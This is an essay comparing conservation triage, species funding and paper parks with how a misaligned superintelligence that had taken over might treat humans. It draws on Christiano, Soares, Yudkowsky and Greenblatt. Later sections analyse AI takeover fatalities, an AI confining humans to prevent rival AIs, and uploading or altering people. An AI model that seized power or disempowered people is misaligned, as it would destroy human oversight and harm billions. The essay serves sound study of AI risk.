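The case for triage is that money spent on one species can't be spent on another, so every agency that funds anything is already choosing. Bottrill and colleagues argued in 2008 that triage is just the efficient use of scarce resources, and that managers already practise it without saying so. Brazill-Boast and colleagues similarly call the alternative to strategic prioritisation "non-strategic prioritisation". Briggs (2009) wanted agencies to recover as many species as possible per dollar, and warned that ignoring cost would probably mean losing more species.

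American spending gives advocates of triage some support. In *Conservation triage or injurious neglect in endangered species recovery*, Gerber found that recovery plans for 1,125 species needed $1.21 billion a year and got less than a quarter of it. Some species received more than their plans recommended, without clearly doing better. Gerber calculated that redirecting only the surplus from plans that were "costly yet futile" would cover the shortfall for more than 180 other species. This is the most persuasive version of triage, because no species would lose money that its plan recommended.

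Critics object that triage leads donors and officials to give up on some species. In *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* (Wiedenfeld, Alberts and colleagues, 2021), several conservationists report that donors and officials have privately told them they won't support species such as the Sumatran rhinoceros or the vaquita, a small porpoise, because they believe those species can't recover. Wiedenfeld and colleagues accept that agencies must decide which species to help first, but not that they must decide which to give up. They argue against triage on the grounds that the budget isn't really fixed and that hardly any species is beyond help.

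They note that conserving the world's species would cost less than a thousandth of the world economy, and that an animal in trouble often attracts donors who would not have given to a different one. They also say that protecting one species' habitat helps its neighbours. New South Wales accounted for this by splitting the cost when two projects needed the same action in the same place, but few of its species lived close enough together for this to make much difference.

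Both sides can cite what happened next in New South Wales. Under its earlier programme, the state carried out all the priority actions for 49 species between 2007 and 2011. For 2017 to 2021, it planned complete projects for more than 300. The main reason for the increase may be that the government committed $100 million to the later programme, which supports the critics' view that budgets can grow. But Brazill-Boast and colleagues think politicians were willing to pay because a transparent ranking showed them what the money would buy.

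The claim that hardly any species is beyond help has had good evidence behind it only since November 2026. Jachowski and Kesler had objected in 2009 that strict triage would have abandoned species that later recovered, and Wiedenfeld and colleagues list several examples, such as a giant tortoise from the Galápagos that went from 15 animals to more than 1,500. But anyone can collect success stories. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026), in *Inevitable fates?*, instead looked for every bird and mammal species that had fallen below 50 wild individuals at any time since 1950. They found 141 for which enough time had passed to judge the outcome:

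| | Species | Recovered to 100 or more | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | 51 | 31 (61%) | 6 (12%) |
| No direct action | 90 | 2 (2%) | 33 (37%) |

Direct action means work such as killing invasive rats, putting up nest boxes, breeding animals in captivity or moving them somewhere safer. Laws and designations without such work were not associated with recovery. The Mauritius kestrel was down to four wild birds in 1974. In 1979 the environmentalist Norman Myers suggested that conservationists might leave it to its "all-but inevitable fate" and spend the money on birds with better prospects. By the late 1990s there were 350 to 500 kestrels, but by 2021 there were fewer than 250.

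The difference between the rows is enormous, but it probably exaggerates what help achieves, because conservationists may have picked the species that were easiest to save. They know how to deal with rats on an island, for example, but not with the malaria that is killing Hawaii's forest birds. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in recorded threats between species that got help and those that didn't, but the threat records are crude. They also found that most of the help began while the species was still declining or soon after it had dropped below 50, so conservationists weren't just choosing populations that were already recovering.

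None of this refutes Weitzman's formula. If the kestrel's chances of recovery were much better than Myers thought, its ΔP was higher, and with the right number the formula might have ranked it near the top. The study shows that the people who supply the numbers have been too pessimistic about very small populations. This error is hard to discover because a species that gets no help usually dies out or stays rare, as predicted. The study also doesn't compare what the projects cost. A 61% success rate could still be poor value if the same money would have saved several species that are more common.

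The critics also demand that planners make zero extinctions an explicit goal, whereas triage aims to save as many species as possible. In the Noah's Ark example, this would mean asking for a budget of 20 and refusing to draw up a plan for 10. That is sensible if the government could easily pay 20, but it leaves Noah without a plan if he gets only 10.

Smith and colleagues complicate both sides' arguments. They found little explicit evidence that anyone had deliberately let one of these species go extinct, apart from the baiji, a Chinese river dolphin. Conservationists knew for more than a decade that the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, was in trouble, but it died out while people were still deciding what to do.

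### The pull of large and popular animals

Most conservation money doesn't depend on any calculation of D, ΔP and C. Guenard, Hughes and colleagues (2025) analysed about 14,600 conservation projects spanning 25 years in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*. Only about 6% of threatened species received any support, while 29% of the money went to species of Least Concern. The projects were worth $1.93 billion, according to *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025), a press release from the researchers' university, HKU. Of the money for reptiles, 87% went to the seven species of marine turtle, although more than a thousand lizards and snakes are threatened.

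The same thing happens among mammals. Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species* reports that large-bodied mammals make up about a third of the group but got 86% of its funding, while bats and rodents got very little. *Toward a more effective funding model for conservation* (Hughes, Cannicci and colleagues, 2025) adds that research on elephants alone received more than $73.5 million. In many regions elephants have filled the available habitat, and managers now give them contraceptives.

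Some of the money spent on safe species may be well spent. An animal can be safe because people pay to protect it, and Weitzman's example with the 99% and the 1% shows that helping a secure species can make sense. The figures also leave out private foundations, and some work on obscure animals may never reach a database. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* raises the same problem. It found conservation action insufficient or absent for 58% of threatened land species, but could not tell how many of them were truly neglected. Still, the missing records would have to be heavily skewed toward other reptiles to explain why turtles get nearly all the reptile money.

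The United States is a useful test because its Fish and Wildlife Service has an official ranking that spending is supposed to follow. Each protected species gets a priority number from 1 to 18, based first on the degree of threat, then on its potential for recovery, and last on its taxonomic distinctiveness. In *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, Moore, Stokes and colleagues compared these numbers with federal and state spending from 1993 to 2016. Two fish, the Chinook salmon and the steelhead, received about a third of all the money. Both have great commercial and recreational value, so Weitzman's U seems to have influenced the spending.

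For most other species, Moore and colleagues found that the official ranking had some influence. One step up on the three-point threat scale was associated with about 15% more spending. But plants and invertebrates received less than a fifth of what amphibians did, even after accounting for priority, range and several other differences. Species whose protection conflicted with economic development received more money, perhaps because the conflict makes protecting them more expensive.

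It is harder to say how much of this is due to charm. In the 1990s, the economists Andrew Metrick and Weitzman found that appeal, which they estimated from body length and type of animal, affected both which species got legal protection and how much was spent on them. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* describes a later study by Bellon, which found that a species' popularity on the internet affected federal funding more than its priority rank did. Moore and colleagues used mentions in English-language books instead, and found that when a species became more prominent, its funding typically rose by about half a percent, or $200 for the median species. These results can both be true, because the big differences are between kinds of animal, and a few more mentions don't change what kind of animal a species is.

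Distinctiveness may be the weakest influence. Moore and colleagues found no sign that mammals, birds, reptiles or amphibians with a long branch of their own on the evolutionary tree were more likely to get legal protection. Species with few close relatives in their genus were somewhat more likely to get it, mainly among plants and invertebrates, but they didn't clearly receive more money afterwards. Humans often give variety as their reason for conservation, but in the American data it has hardly any effect on where they spend their money. This counts against the idea that a powerful protector will look after whatever adds most to the world's variety.

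In an article by Dillon (1999), Weitzman complained that nobody could name a unit for measuring the success of endangered species programmes, whereas health economists could at least count lives saved. Without such a unit, he said, "we don't know how to judge whether the policies are good or bad". A protector can spend money for decades on something other than what it believes it values.

### Leaving the choice to software

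A computer program doesn't favor elephants over other species unless someone designs it to. In 2022, Silvestro and colleagues introduced CAPTAIN, which plans nature reserves using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many choices and learns which ones earn a reward. Under a limited budget, it saved more species from extinction than plans that picked areas at random or chose those with the most species.

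CAPTAIN's users choose which measure of biodiversity it optimizes. If the reward depends on how many species survive, a snail counts for as much as a gorilla, and the places left unprotected will tend to be those where a reserve would save few species for the money. Such a system removes the bias towards large animals, but it still leaves some species unprotected. It also does not account for anything its reward omits, such as how many animals of each species are left once the species is safe.

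### Where humans would rank

If a superintelligence ranked species by Weitzman's formula, humans would gain little from their distinctiveness, since the aardvark and many other species are more distinctive. U could be much larger. It covers anything the AI might like about humans or want from them. The human record suggests that this matters more than distinctiveness, since the seven marine turtles, for example, didn't get their funding because of unusual genes. What an AI would like depends on its training.

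How much protection would improve humanity's chances of survival depends on what threatens us. Humans are a species of Least Concern, so New South Wales would score the benefit of a project to save them at about zero and rank it at the bottom. If the main danger were the AI's own plans, because it wanted the land or the energy, the benefit could be close to the maximum. Protection would then mostly mean leaving people alone, which is also more likely to work than a project with ten difficult steps.

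Cost affected the ranking in New South Wales more than any other factor. The equivalent for the AI would be whatever it gave up by holding back. Humans are large animals that occupy most of the habitable land, and in that respect they look like the expensive species at the bottom of the list.

An AI could improve humanity's rank by making the project smaller. The experts in New South Wales had instructions to find the minimum number of sites that would give each species a 95% chance of survival, not to protect it everywhere it lived. Suppose that keeping a small human population takes 1 unit of resources and gives humanity a 95% chance of survival, and that keeping everyone takes 1,000 units and raises the chance to 99%. The first unit adds 95 percentage points, while the other 999 add 4 in total, so each of those adds about 24,000 times less. A protector that ranked these as two separate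 projects might put the first near the top of its list and never get to the second. Humanity would then meet the New South Wales standard, but nearly everyone alive today would be left unprotected.

A species' rank matters much less if the budget is large. A species near the bottom of the list goes unprotected only if the money runs out before the protector gets to it, and an AI might have so much to spend that even a very small share would pay for every project, including expensive ones.

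## Whether a small amount of concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, argued in 2023 that an AI with that many resources would hardly need to care about humans to spare them. He was commenting on Nate Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, and objecting to a claim that Soares and Yudkowsky kept making, that an AI which took over would care so little about people that it would use their atoms for something else.

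Christiano measures kindness as a share of resources: how much an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He puts the human share at well over a millionth. People do kill cows, but only because they gain something by it, and he thinks they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Let k be the share an AI would spend on the wishes of weaker beings, and c the share that sparing humans would cost it. Humans then survive if

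k > c

Christiano thought that an AI with a k of a billionth wouldn't have to let anyone die. Such an AI would be at least a thousand times less kind than humans. He was less sure about a trillionth, because the AI might find it worthwhile only to store people's brains as data.

Nobody knows what k would be for an AI. Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that it would be below a trillionth, a million times less than in humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. He saw little basis for that confidence. An agent with a large, messy collection of desires has many chances to end up with a kind one, and training would barely select against a kindness that used only a millionth of the agent's resources. Language models also learn by imitating people, and their developers reward them for treating people well. Christiano thought these pressures towards kindness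 looked stronger than the ones that shaped humans.

A sceptic could object that Christiano focuses on kindness only because humans happen to be kind and so find it natural. He answered that this would be a fair complaint if he had predicted that AIs would like art, but any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind to it, so he hadn't picked the question to suit the answer. That answers the objection, but one species is still a very small sample. Christiano also accepted that if developers kept training an AI on cases where kindness was a serious handicap, the kindness would eventually disappear.

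He put the probability that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, with rapid industrialization and conflict as the likely causes. He also thought that handing over control would probably be a mistake even if billions of people didn't die.

### What the AI would do with its concern

Soares doubted that a small amount of concern would achieve what Christiano hoped. "Helping weak agents get what they want" has many possible meanings, and he expected most of them to turn out badly for humans. An AI might grant people's wishes, and perhaps only people who wished very carefully would survive. It might instead act on what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after long reflection. Soares asked what such an AI would do for a baby, and whether it would let the baby grow up. He thought the AI could work out which meaning humans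 would prefer but would have no particular reason to adopt it.

Christiano found this unconvincing because most people try something else when the creatures they are trying to help plainly hate it. He thought people don't need a theory of what the creatures would want on reflection to see that they shouldn't kill them. Soares was more worried about a slower failure, in which the creatures agree to each step and end up in a situation they would have rejected at the start.

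Soares also argued that an agent may care about something and still spend nothing on it, because it would rather spend on something similar. If someone offered to satisfy the preferences of all fish for $5, he said, he might pay. He wouldn't if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings that understood friendship. He suspected that humans who met a young alien civilization would feel the same temptation.

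The conservation record gives this reply some support. Marine turtles get nearly all the money for reptiles, so a threatened lizard gains very little from a larger reptile budget. Humans could likewise gain very little when an AI devotes more resources to weaker minds, if nearly all of those resources go to other minds.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, thought an AI might start with something like human kindness and lose it on reflection, because it might see no reason to favour existing minds over better ones that could exist. He compared this to someone from an earlier age being shocked that modern people do nothing for the gods in the sky. Modern people do nothing for the gods because they no longer find the idea useful, not out of cruelty. Christiano replied that people wouldn't drop 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures however long they thought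 about it, and that most people would be surprised to hear otherwise.

The exchange made Soares think it a little more likely that an AI would keep the existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. Christiano would then be right about extinction, but the survivors might not be glad to have been kept alive.

### Forty-one stones

Yudkowsky and Soares address this on their book's website, under the question *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* They agree that it might be. But they write that keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would also be a negligible expense, and you almost certainly don't do it. Most people could also easily afford enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but they don't feed it.

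A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the AI would still not spare that power unless it cared more about keeping people alive than about anything else it could do with 800 gigawatts.

They also think the AI would have to give up more than this to spare us. It would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn the ground into space probes. Later it might surround the Sun with solar collectors. It would then have to leave a moving gap to keep sunlight on Earth, which is awkward because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. It would also have to direct the collectors' waste heat to avoid overheating Earth. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, a tiny share but some 200,000 times the energy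 that human bodies use. A frugal AI that wanted to preserve only the humans would therefore have a reason to move them indoors.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to quantify this in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he called low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He asked what would happen if misaligned AIs, which seriously violate their developers' intentions, took effectively all power.

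Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying it. The AI would have to build shelters and move people into them, or hold back the most destructive parts of its industry for a while. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, so a delay would slightly reduce the resources the AI could ever use. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of its long-run resources. Preserving Earth's environment would take more than preserving only the people, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (working copies of their minds on a computer) might take about a trillionth.

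If these figures are right, c is extremely small, and an AI as kind as Christiano thinks humans are could pay it a thousand times over. Greenblatt nevertheless expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over. He considers three ways this could happen:

| Cause | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction do | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% chance that many do | 4% |
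| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover assume that industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. Greenblatt combines the rows into a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 50%. He counts people as dead if the AI uploads them or rewires their brains in ways they would reject on reflection.

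A small amount of concern matters mostly in the first row. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to save them. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives about 70%. He raises this figure slightly because the AI might care a great deal, which he gives a 30% chance, or might not want to expand quickly.

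Everything in that row depends on the 85%. Greenblatt said in a later comment that perhaps 60% of his confidence rested on trade and 40% on the AI being slightly nice. By trade he means that somebody else with power, such as aliens the AI might meet, could reward it for keeping humans alive. One reader of the Redwood Research notes thought the chance of the AI caring even a little was 10 to 15% at most, with only about 1% for concern that came from its training. With 12% in place of 85%, the product falls from about 70% to about 10%. They agree on the logic and that keeping humans alive would take few of the AI's resources, but they differ by a factor of seven on this probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

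### Impatience, races and neglect

Greenblatt describes three situations in which a small motive would not be enough. In the first, the AI is impatient. His figure of a billionth is a share of everything the AI could obtain over billions of years, which makes sense only if the AI values the distant future about as much as the present. If it discounted the future at 5% a year, as a human investor might, it would lose about 0.4% of everything it cared about by waiting a month. That is four million times Greenblatt's figure and four thousand times the millionth that Christiano claims for humans. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal.

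Several AIs might also be racing each other for resources, with no way to agree on limits. An AI that stopped to build shelters could lose a large part of its share to rivals that didn't, so sparing humans would mean giving up much more than a billionth of its resources. Greenblatt thinks AIs would probably manage to coordinate before they were boiling the oceans.

The third danger is that the AI might never get around to acting on its concern for humans. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations are very bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, died out in much this way, although Australia could have afforded to save it. A superintelligence would presumably be better organized, and Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI.

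### Peaches and apples

A commenter on Greenblatt's estimates thought they made a more basic mistake in assuming that an AI that cares slightly will set aside a slight share of its resources. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit money on apples. If preserving Earth means giving up one galaxy, that may be only a billionth of the galaxies the AI can reach, but it is still a hundred billion stars. The AI will weigh Earth against that galaxy, and the number of other galaxies it owns won't affect the choice.

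Whether this is right depends on the form of the AI's preferences. Suppose the AI divides its resources R between x for humans and y for everything else, and gives humans a small weight w. It might try to maximize

w × ln(x) + (1 − w) × ln(y)

The logarithms mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The best choice is then x = wR, so an AI with a weight of a millionth spends exactly a millionth of its resources on humans, however rich it becomes. But it might instead maximize

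w × x + (1 − w) × y

in which each unit adds as much as the last. It then spends nothing on humans unless w is above one half. The weight is the same in both formulas, and humans get a millionth of the universe from one and nothing from the other. Weitzman's plan for Noah was "extreme" for much the same reason.

An AI can also place a fixed value on each person's life. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85% imagined an AI that loses 1 point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid doing so. But it would kill them if sparing them delayed it enough to lose a single galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

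Greenblatt replied that he had meant the other kind of caring, in which an agent keeps giving up a small share of its resources even after it discovers how much it has. He thinks this kind is fairly natural, since even near-utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The commenter agreed that humans often behave this way but thought it a poor description of a typical agent trained by reinforcement learning.

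A taste for variety would help here. An agent that gets less from each additional galaxy of the same kind behaves more like the logarithmic formula. The commenter also mentioned this exception, but added that someone with a modest taste for variety might buy only their five favourite fruits, and so never buy apples if apples ranked tenth.

### What humans spend on nature

Anyone can check Christiano's claim about humans. The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* estimates how much money went into protecting nature in 2023 and how much went into harming it. The protective spending came to $220 billion and covers "nature-based solutions", which are projects that protect, restore or manage ecosystems for the sake of the climate, the land or biodiversity.

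UNEP also calculated that the world needs to spend $571 billion a year by 2030, which is 0.5% of world output according to Scimex's *For every dollar we spend protecting nature, we spend $30 destroying it* (2026). That puts world output at about $114 trillion, and $220 billion is about 0.19% of it. Outlook Business' *Global Finance Still Favours Nature-Damaging Activities Over Protection, Says Report* attributes $66 billion of that to sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, which aren't conservation in the usual sense. Without them the total is $154 billion, or 0.135%.

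So humans spend a little more than a thousandth of what they produce on protecting nature, over a thousand times the share that Christiano named. He was right by a wide margin, at least on this count. A much stricter count falls short of that share. The 14,600 conservation projects that Guenard and colleagues analysed came to about $77 million a year, and a millionth of world output is $114 million a year. But their data leave out a lot of spending. Rich countries alone gave poorer ones $16.8 billion for projects aimed specifically at biodiversity in 2023, according to the British government's *Biodiversity Finance Trends Dashboard 2025* (2025).

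Christiano was talking about respecting what animals want, and much of this money has little to do with that. People restore wetlands partly to protect their own houses from flooding, and a project to save a rare bird may begin by poisoning thousands of rats. Humans also spend far more on eating cows than on respecting cows' preferences. The thousandth is best treated as a generous upper estimate of human kindness to other species.

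Even so, the money hasn't stopped the decline. Monitored wildlife populations have fallen by an average of 73% since 1970, a figure that Altiorem's *State of finance for nature 2026* repeats from UNEP. They might have fallen further without the money, and direct help has clearly saved some species. But the comparison would not be reassuring even if an AI's concern for humans were a thousand times greater than Christiano's argument needs and equal to humanity's concern for nature.

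The reason is that, by UNEP's accounts, governments and businesses put $7.3 trillion into activities that directly harm nature in 2023, equal to 6.4% of world output and 33 times the protective spending. ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* divides this into $4.9 trillion of private money, mostly for utilities, industry, energy and basic materials, and $2.4 trillion of public subsidies for things such as fossil fuels, farming and water. Private sources put only $23 billion into protection, and more than 200 times as much into harmful activities.

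These totals depend heavily on what one counts. Altiorem's *A comprehensive overview of global biodiversity finance* gives an older OECD estimate, covering only government support, of about $500 billion a year, or five to six times all biodiversity spending. People spend the $7.3 trillion because they want electricity and food, not to destroy nature, and they could get much of both in less harmful ways, so protecting nature would cost them less than 6.4% of world output. But even if only a tenth of that spending really conflicted with protecting nature, it would still be more than four times what they spend on protection.

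The gap would remain even if governments kept their promises. In 2022 they agreed to cut harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion a year, about 7% of the harmful total. If they did that and also raised protective spending to the full $571 billion, harmful money would still be twelve times protective spending. They are a long way from doing either. Nature Seychelles' *We are funding environmental destruction and underfunding conservation* reports that in the UN's 2026 review of its 23 conservation targets, biodiversity finance tied for last and subsidy reform ranked only slightly higher.

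Conservation therefore bears out Christiano's estimate of k and shows how little k means by itself. The outcome depends on k divided by c:

| Case | k | c | k / c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and nature, 2023 | 0.135% | 6.4% | 1/47 |
| Patient AI that gives weaker beings a millionth | 1 millionth | 1 billionth | 1,000 |
| The same AI if it discounts the future at 5% a year | 1 millionth | 0.4% | 1/4,000 |
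| Patient AI that gives weaker beings a trillionth | 1 trillionth | 1 billionth | 1/1,000 |

The first row uses all the money that harms nature as a crude stand-in for the cost of protection. The other rows use Greenblatt's figure for c, with a one-month delay for the impatient AI. Humans are by far the kindest protectors in the table, but nature still does badly under them because they want so much of what it needs.

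### Whether the conflict would be smaller for an AI

There is good reason to expect less conflict between an AI and humans than between humans and wildlife. Humans share a planet with the animals they protect and have nowhere else to grow food, while an AI could expand mostly in space. Greenblatt thinks that leaving Earth undamaged would delay a patient AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. No human government has been able to protect its wildlife by giving up anywhere near so small a share of what it expects to own.

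That holds only if a single decision-maker weighs the whole cost against the whole benefit, and humans don't make decisions that way. Ending a harmful subsidy would save a government money, so humanity doesn't need to spend the $2.4 trillion to be prosperous. The subsidies survive because their recipients want to keep them. If there were many AIs with different goals, what happened to humans could similarly depend on the AIs that cared about them least, even if the average AI was quite willing to use resources to protect them.

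The timing is also bad for humans, because an AI would decide what to do with them long before its resources peaked. In its first years it would have little beyond Earth, and the power stations, mines and factories it needed would be in places where people live.

People could also still be dangerous to the AI during those years. Soares has pointed out that if humanity had just built one superintelligence, it might build another that could be a serious rival to the first. Gorillas have never been able to create a rival to humans. For this reason, Greenblatt expects slight concern to prevent few of the deaths in the takeover itself.

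If leaving humans free gave the AI even a one in 100,000 chance of losing everything to a rival, its expected loss would be a hundred-thousandth of its resources. That is ten thousand times the loss from the delay, and ten times more than an AI with a k of a millionth would accept. But the AI could remove nearly all of that risk without killing anyone, by keeping people where they couldn't build advanced computers. The expected loss would then fall back to about a billionth of its resources, far less than the same AI would accept.

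## Reserves that exist mainly on paper

Keeping people somewhere they couldn't build a rival AI would mean setting aside land for them, which is also how humans protect most wild species. But declaring a reserve doesn't by itself stop anyone from doing anything. Conservationists use the term "paper park" for a reserve that exists in law but has little or no effect in practice.

A government can, without meaning to, create a reserve that looks the same on a map as one that works but protects little. It may pick an area that nobody wanted, where there is no harm to prevent. Or it may pick an area that people do want but send no rangers, or write so many exemptions into the law that farmers and fishing fleets can carry on as before.

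### Coverage and the Yerevan review

In August 2026, protected areas covered 17.36% of the world's land and inland waters and 9.81% of the sea, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*, a database to which governments report. Including places that conserve nature without being formal reserves raises the figures to 18.45% and 10.03%. Coverage is thinnest far from shore. IUCN's *World reaches milestone* puts it at 1.66% of the high seas, which belong to no country and make up more than 60% of the ocean's surface.

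In 2022, nearly every country agreed to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030. Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* reports that national commitments add up to only about 23%. The 30% goal is one of 23 targets for 2030, and a draft of a UN report found countries falling short on 22 of them (Dunne, Dwyer and Chandrasekhar, *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030*, 2026). The report was written for a meeting in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, where governments reviewed their progress and agreed that the targets "will not be achieved" unless countries act much faster (Carbon Brief, *COP17*, 2026). The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026) scored the target for protected areas at 0.38 out of 1. It found that the area under protection was growing but that countries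 lacked the money and capacity to do the rest.

The 30% target also requires countries to manage their reserves properly. But its main indicator is the area covered, and countries can choose whether to report on how well their reserves work. *Protected and conserved area effectiveness* (Klimmek, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) found that the global database held a management assessment for only 6.7% of the areas on its list. Until recently, those entries recorded only that an assessment had taken place, not its result. Some countries have hesitated to share results for fear of losing funding. A government therefore gets as much credit towards the target for a paper park as for a working reserve of the same size, which costs much more.

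### Why simple comparisons flatter reserves

Forests usually survive better inside reserves than outside them, but this doesn't show that the reserves saved them. Papunen, Maeda and Eklund (2026) explain in *Earth observation and causal inference in assessing protected area effectiveness* that governments tend to put reserves in remote or high places, where people would have done less damage anyway.

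Suppose that farmers clear 1% of a country's mountain forest and 20% of its lowland forest every decade. The government puts 90% of its reserves in the mountains and 10% in the lowlands, and the farmers ignore them completely. Half of the unprotected forest is in the mountains and half in the lowlands. The loss over a decade is then

inside reserves: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

outside reserves: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

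The reserves seem to have cut the loss by more than 70%, although they did nothing at all.

Most researchers use matching because they can't assign protection to sites at random, as they would assign treatments to patients in a drug trial. They compare each protected site with an unprotected one that is similar in ways that affect how much people damage it, such as slope, elevation and distance from a city. In the example, they would compare mountains with mountains and lowlands with lowlands, and the apparent benefit would disappear.

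Matching removes only the differences that somebody has measured. If officials protected a valley because they had heard that a developer was about to buy it, a map of slopes and roads would not show this. A reserve can also drive loggers onto the land next door. If that land is the comparison site, the extra logging there makes the reserve look more effective than it is.

A stronger design adds time. Researchers count the animals at a protected site and at a similar unprotected one, both before and after the date of protection. This is called a before-after-control-intervention design, and its estimate is

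effect = (after − before, in the reserve) − (after − before, at the unprotected site)

Here are some invented duck counts:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland that became a reserve | 100 | 130 |
| Similar wetland without protection | 80 | 120 |

The reserve gained 30 ducks while the other wetland gained 40, so the estimated effect of protection is −10. Looking only at the reserve would suggest an effect of +30, because duck numbers increased at both wetlands. Comparing the two wetlands only afterwards would suggest +10, because the reserve had more ducks to begin with. The estimate of −10 assumes that duck numbers at the two wetlands would have changed by the same amount if neither had become a reserve.

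The choice of design often changes the result. *Protected areas have a mixed impact on waterbirds, but management helps* (Wauchope, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied all three methods to real counts of waterbirds. Looking only at the reserve before and after protection gave a different result from the full design for 37% of populations. Comparing protected with unprotected sites, as many earlier studies had done, gave a different result from the full design for 50%.

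The simple methods erred in both directions. In the comparison between sites, 57% of the populations that seemed to have benefited from protection turned out not to have benefited, and 92% of those that seemed to have been harmed turned out to be unharmed. Simple comparisons overstate the benefit of reserves when governments choose places that were already safe, and understate it when governments choose places that were already in trouble.

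### Human pressure on 12,315 reserves

The largest matched study of reserves beyond forests found that reserves had not, on average, reduced human pressure compared with matched land that had no protection. *A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas* (Geldmann, Manica and colleagues, 2019) examined 12,315 reserves in 152 countries, which made up more than 80% of the area under protection in 1995. It tracked changes between 1995 and 2010 in an index of human pressure that combines population density, cropland and lights visible from space at night. Pressure rose inside reserves in every part of the world.

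That average combines very different regional results. Pressure rose less inside reserves than on the matched land in North America, Australasia, and the region covering Europe and northern Asia, but it rose more inside reserves in sub-Saharan Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Central and South America. Farming was the main problem. In sub-Saharan Africa, cropland expanded almost twice as fast inside reserves as on the matched land outside. Reserves did better in countries with higher human development.

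Geldmann and colleagues suggest two ways that creating a reserve could make things worse. The first is that it can weaken local people's rights to the land. A village might have kept outsiders away when the land was its own, but once the land belongs to the state, it goes unguarded unless the state sends someone. The second is that by 1995 farmers in the tropics were already using most of the good, easily reached land outside reserves, so new farms had to go elsewhere, which could include the reserves themselves. The data couldn't show which explanation was right.

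The result sounds slightly worse than it is. The index leaves out hunting and invasive species, so a reserve that kept out poachers and nothing else would show no benefit. When Geldmann and colleagues looked only at forest reserves in the Brazilian Amazon, Madagascar and Sumatra, pressure had risen less inside than outside, as earlier studies had found. Reserves in grassland and savanna seem to do worse than those in forests, perhaps because farmers can plough grassland without cutting down trees first.

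The reserves that did worst relative to their matched sites tended to be remote ones that had been under little pressure in 1995. Geldmann and colleagues suggest that people may have moved into these frontier areas to farm, or that illegal activity is easier where nobody is watching. A reserve can be safe for decades because it is remote and then lose that protection rather quickly, which matters for anyone who expects to be safe in a place that nobody wants.

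### Strict rules in quiet places

If poverty and weak government fully explained paper parks, the European Union should have few of them, because its members are mostly rich and have working courts.

The European Union now designates 26% of its land as protected. *An Evaluation of Protected Area Policies in the European Union* (Grupp, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) examines reserves that governments created there between 1985 and 2019. Because the reserves began in different years, the researchers could compare changes on land after it gained protection with changes on other land over the same period. They found no meaningful effect on vegetation or night lights in any decade, country or type of land.

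Their explanation is that governments apply strict protection where few people want to build and weak protection where many do, so neither prevents much development. Governments have reasons to do this. A country bears the cost of giving up development but shares the benefits to nature with everybody else, and the cheapest way to meet a target for protected area is to protect land that has no other use.

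The effect of a reserve is roughly a product:

loss avoided = loss expected without protection × share of it that protection prevents

Some made-up numbers show what the European pattern does to it:

| Reserve | Loss expected | Share prevented | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules, land nobody wants | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Weak rules, land people want | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Strict rules, land people want | 40% | 90% | 36% |

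The strict reserve on unwanted land would rank first for habitat condition. It would still have 99.8% of its habitat at the end, but almost none of that would be due to the reserve.

Vegetation and lights are crude measures, though. A European reserve might save a rare orchid by changing when farmers mow a meadow, and satellite images would show the same green field as before. Geldmann and colleagues did find that pressure grew somewhat more slowly inside reserves across the much larger region that includes Europe. Many of the places that matter most for the survival of species also have some protection. The UN Statistics Division's *Life on land* counts more than 16,600 such sites, and about two thirds of them lie at least partly inside reserves or other conserved areas, though the protected part may be only a small corner.

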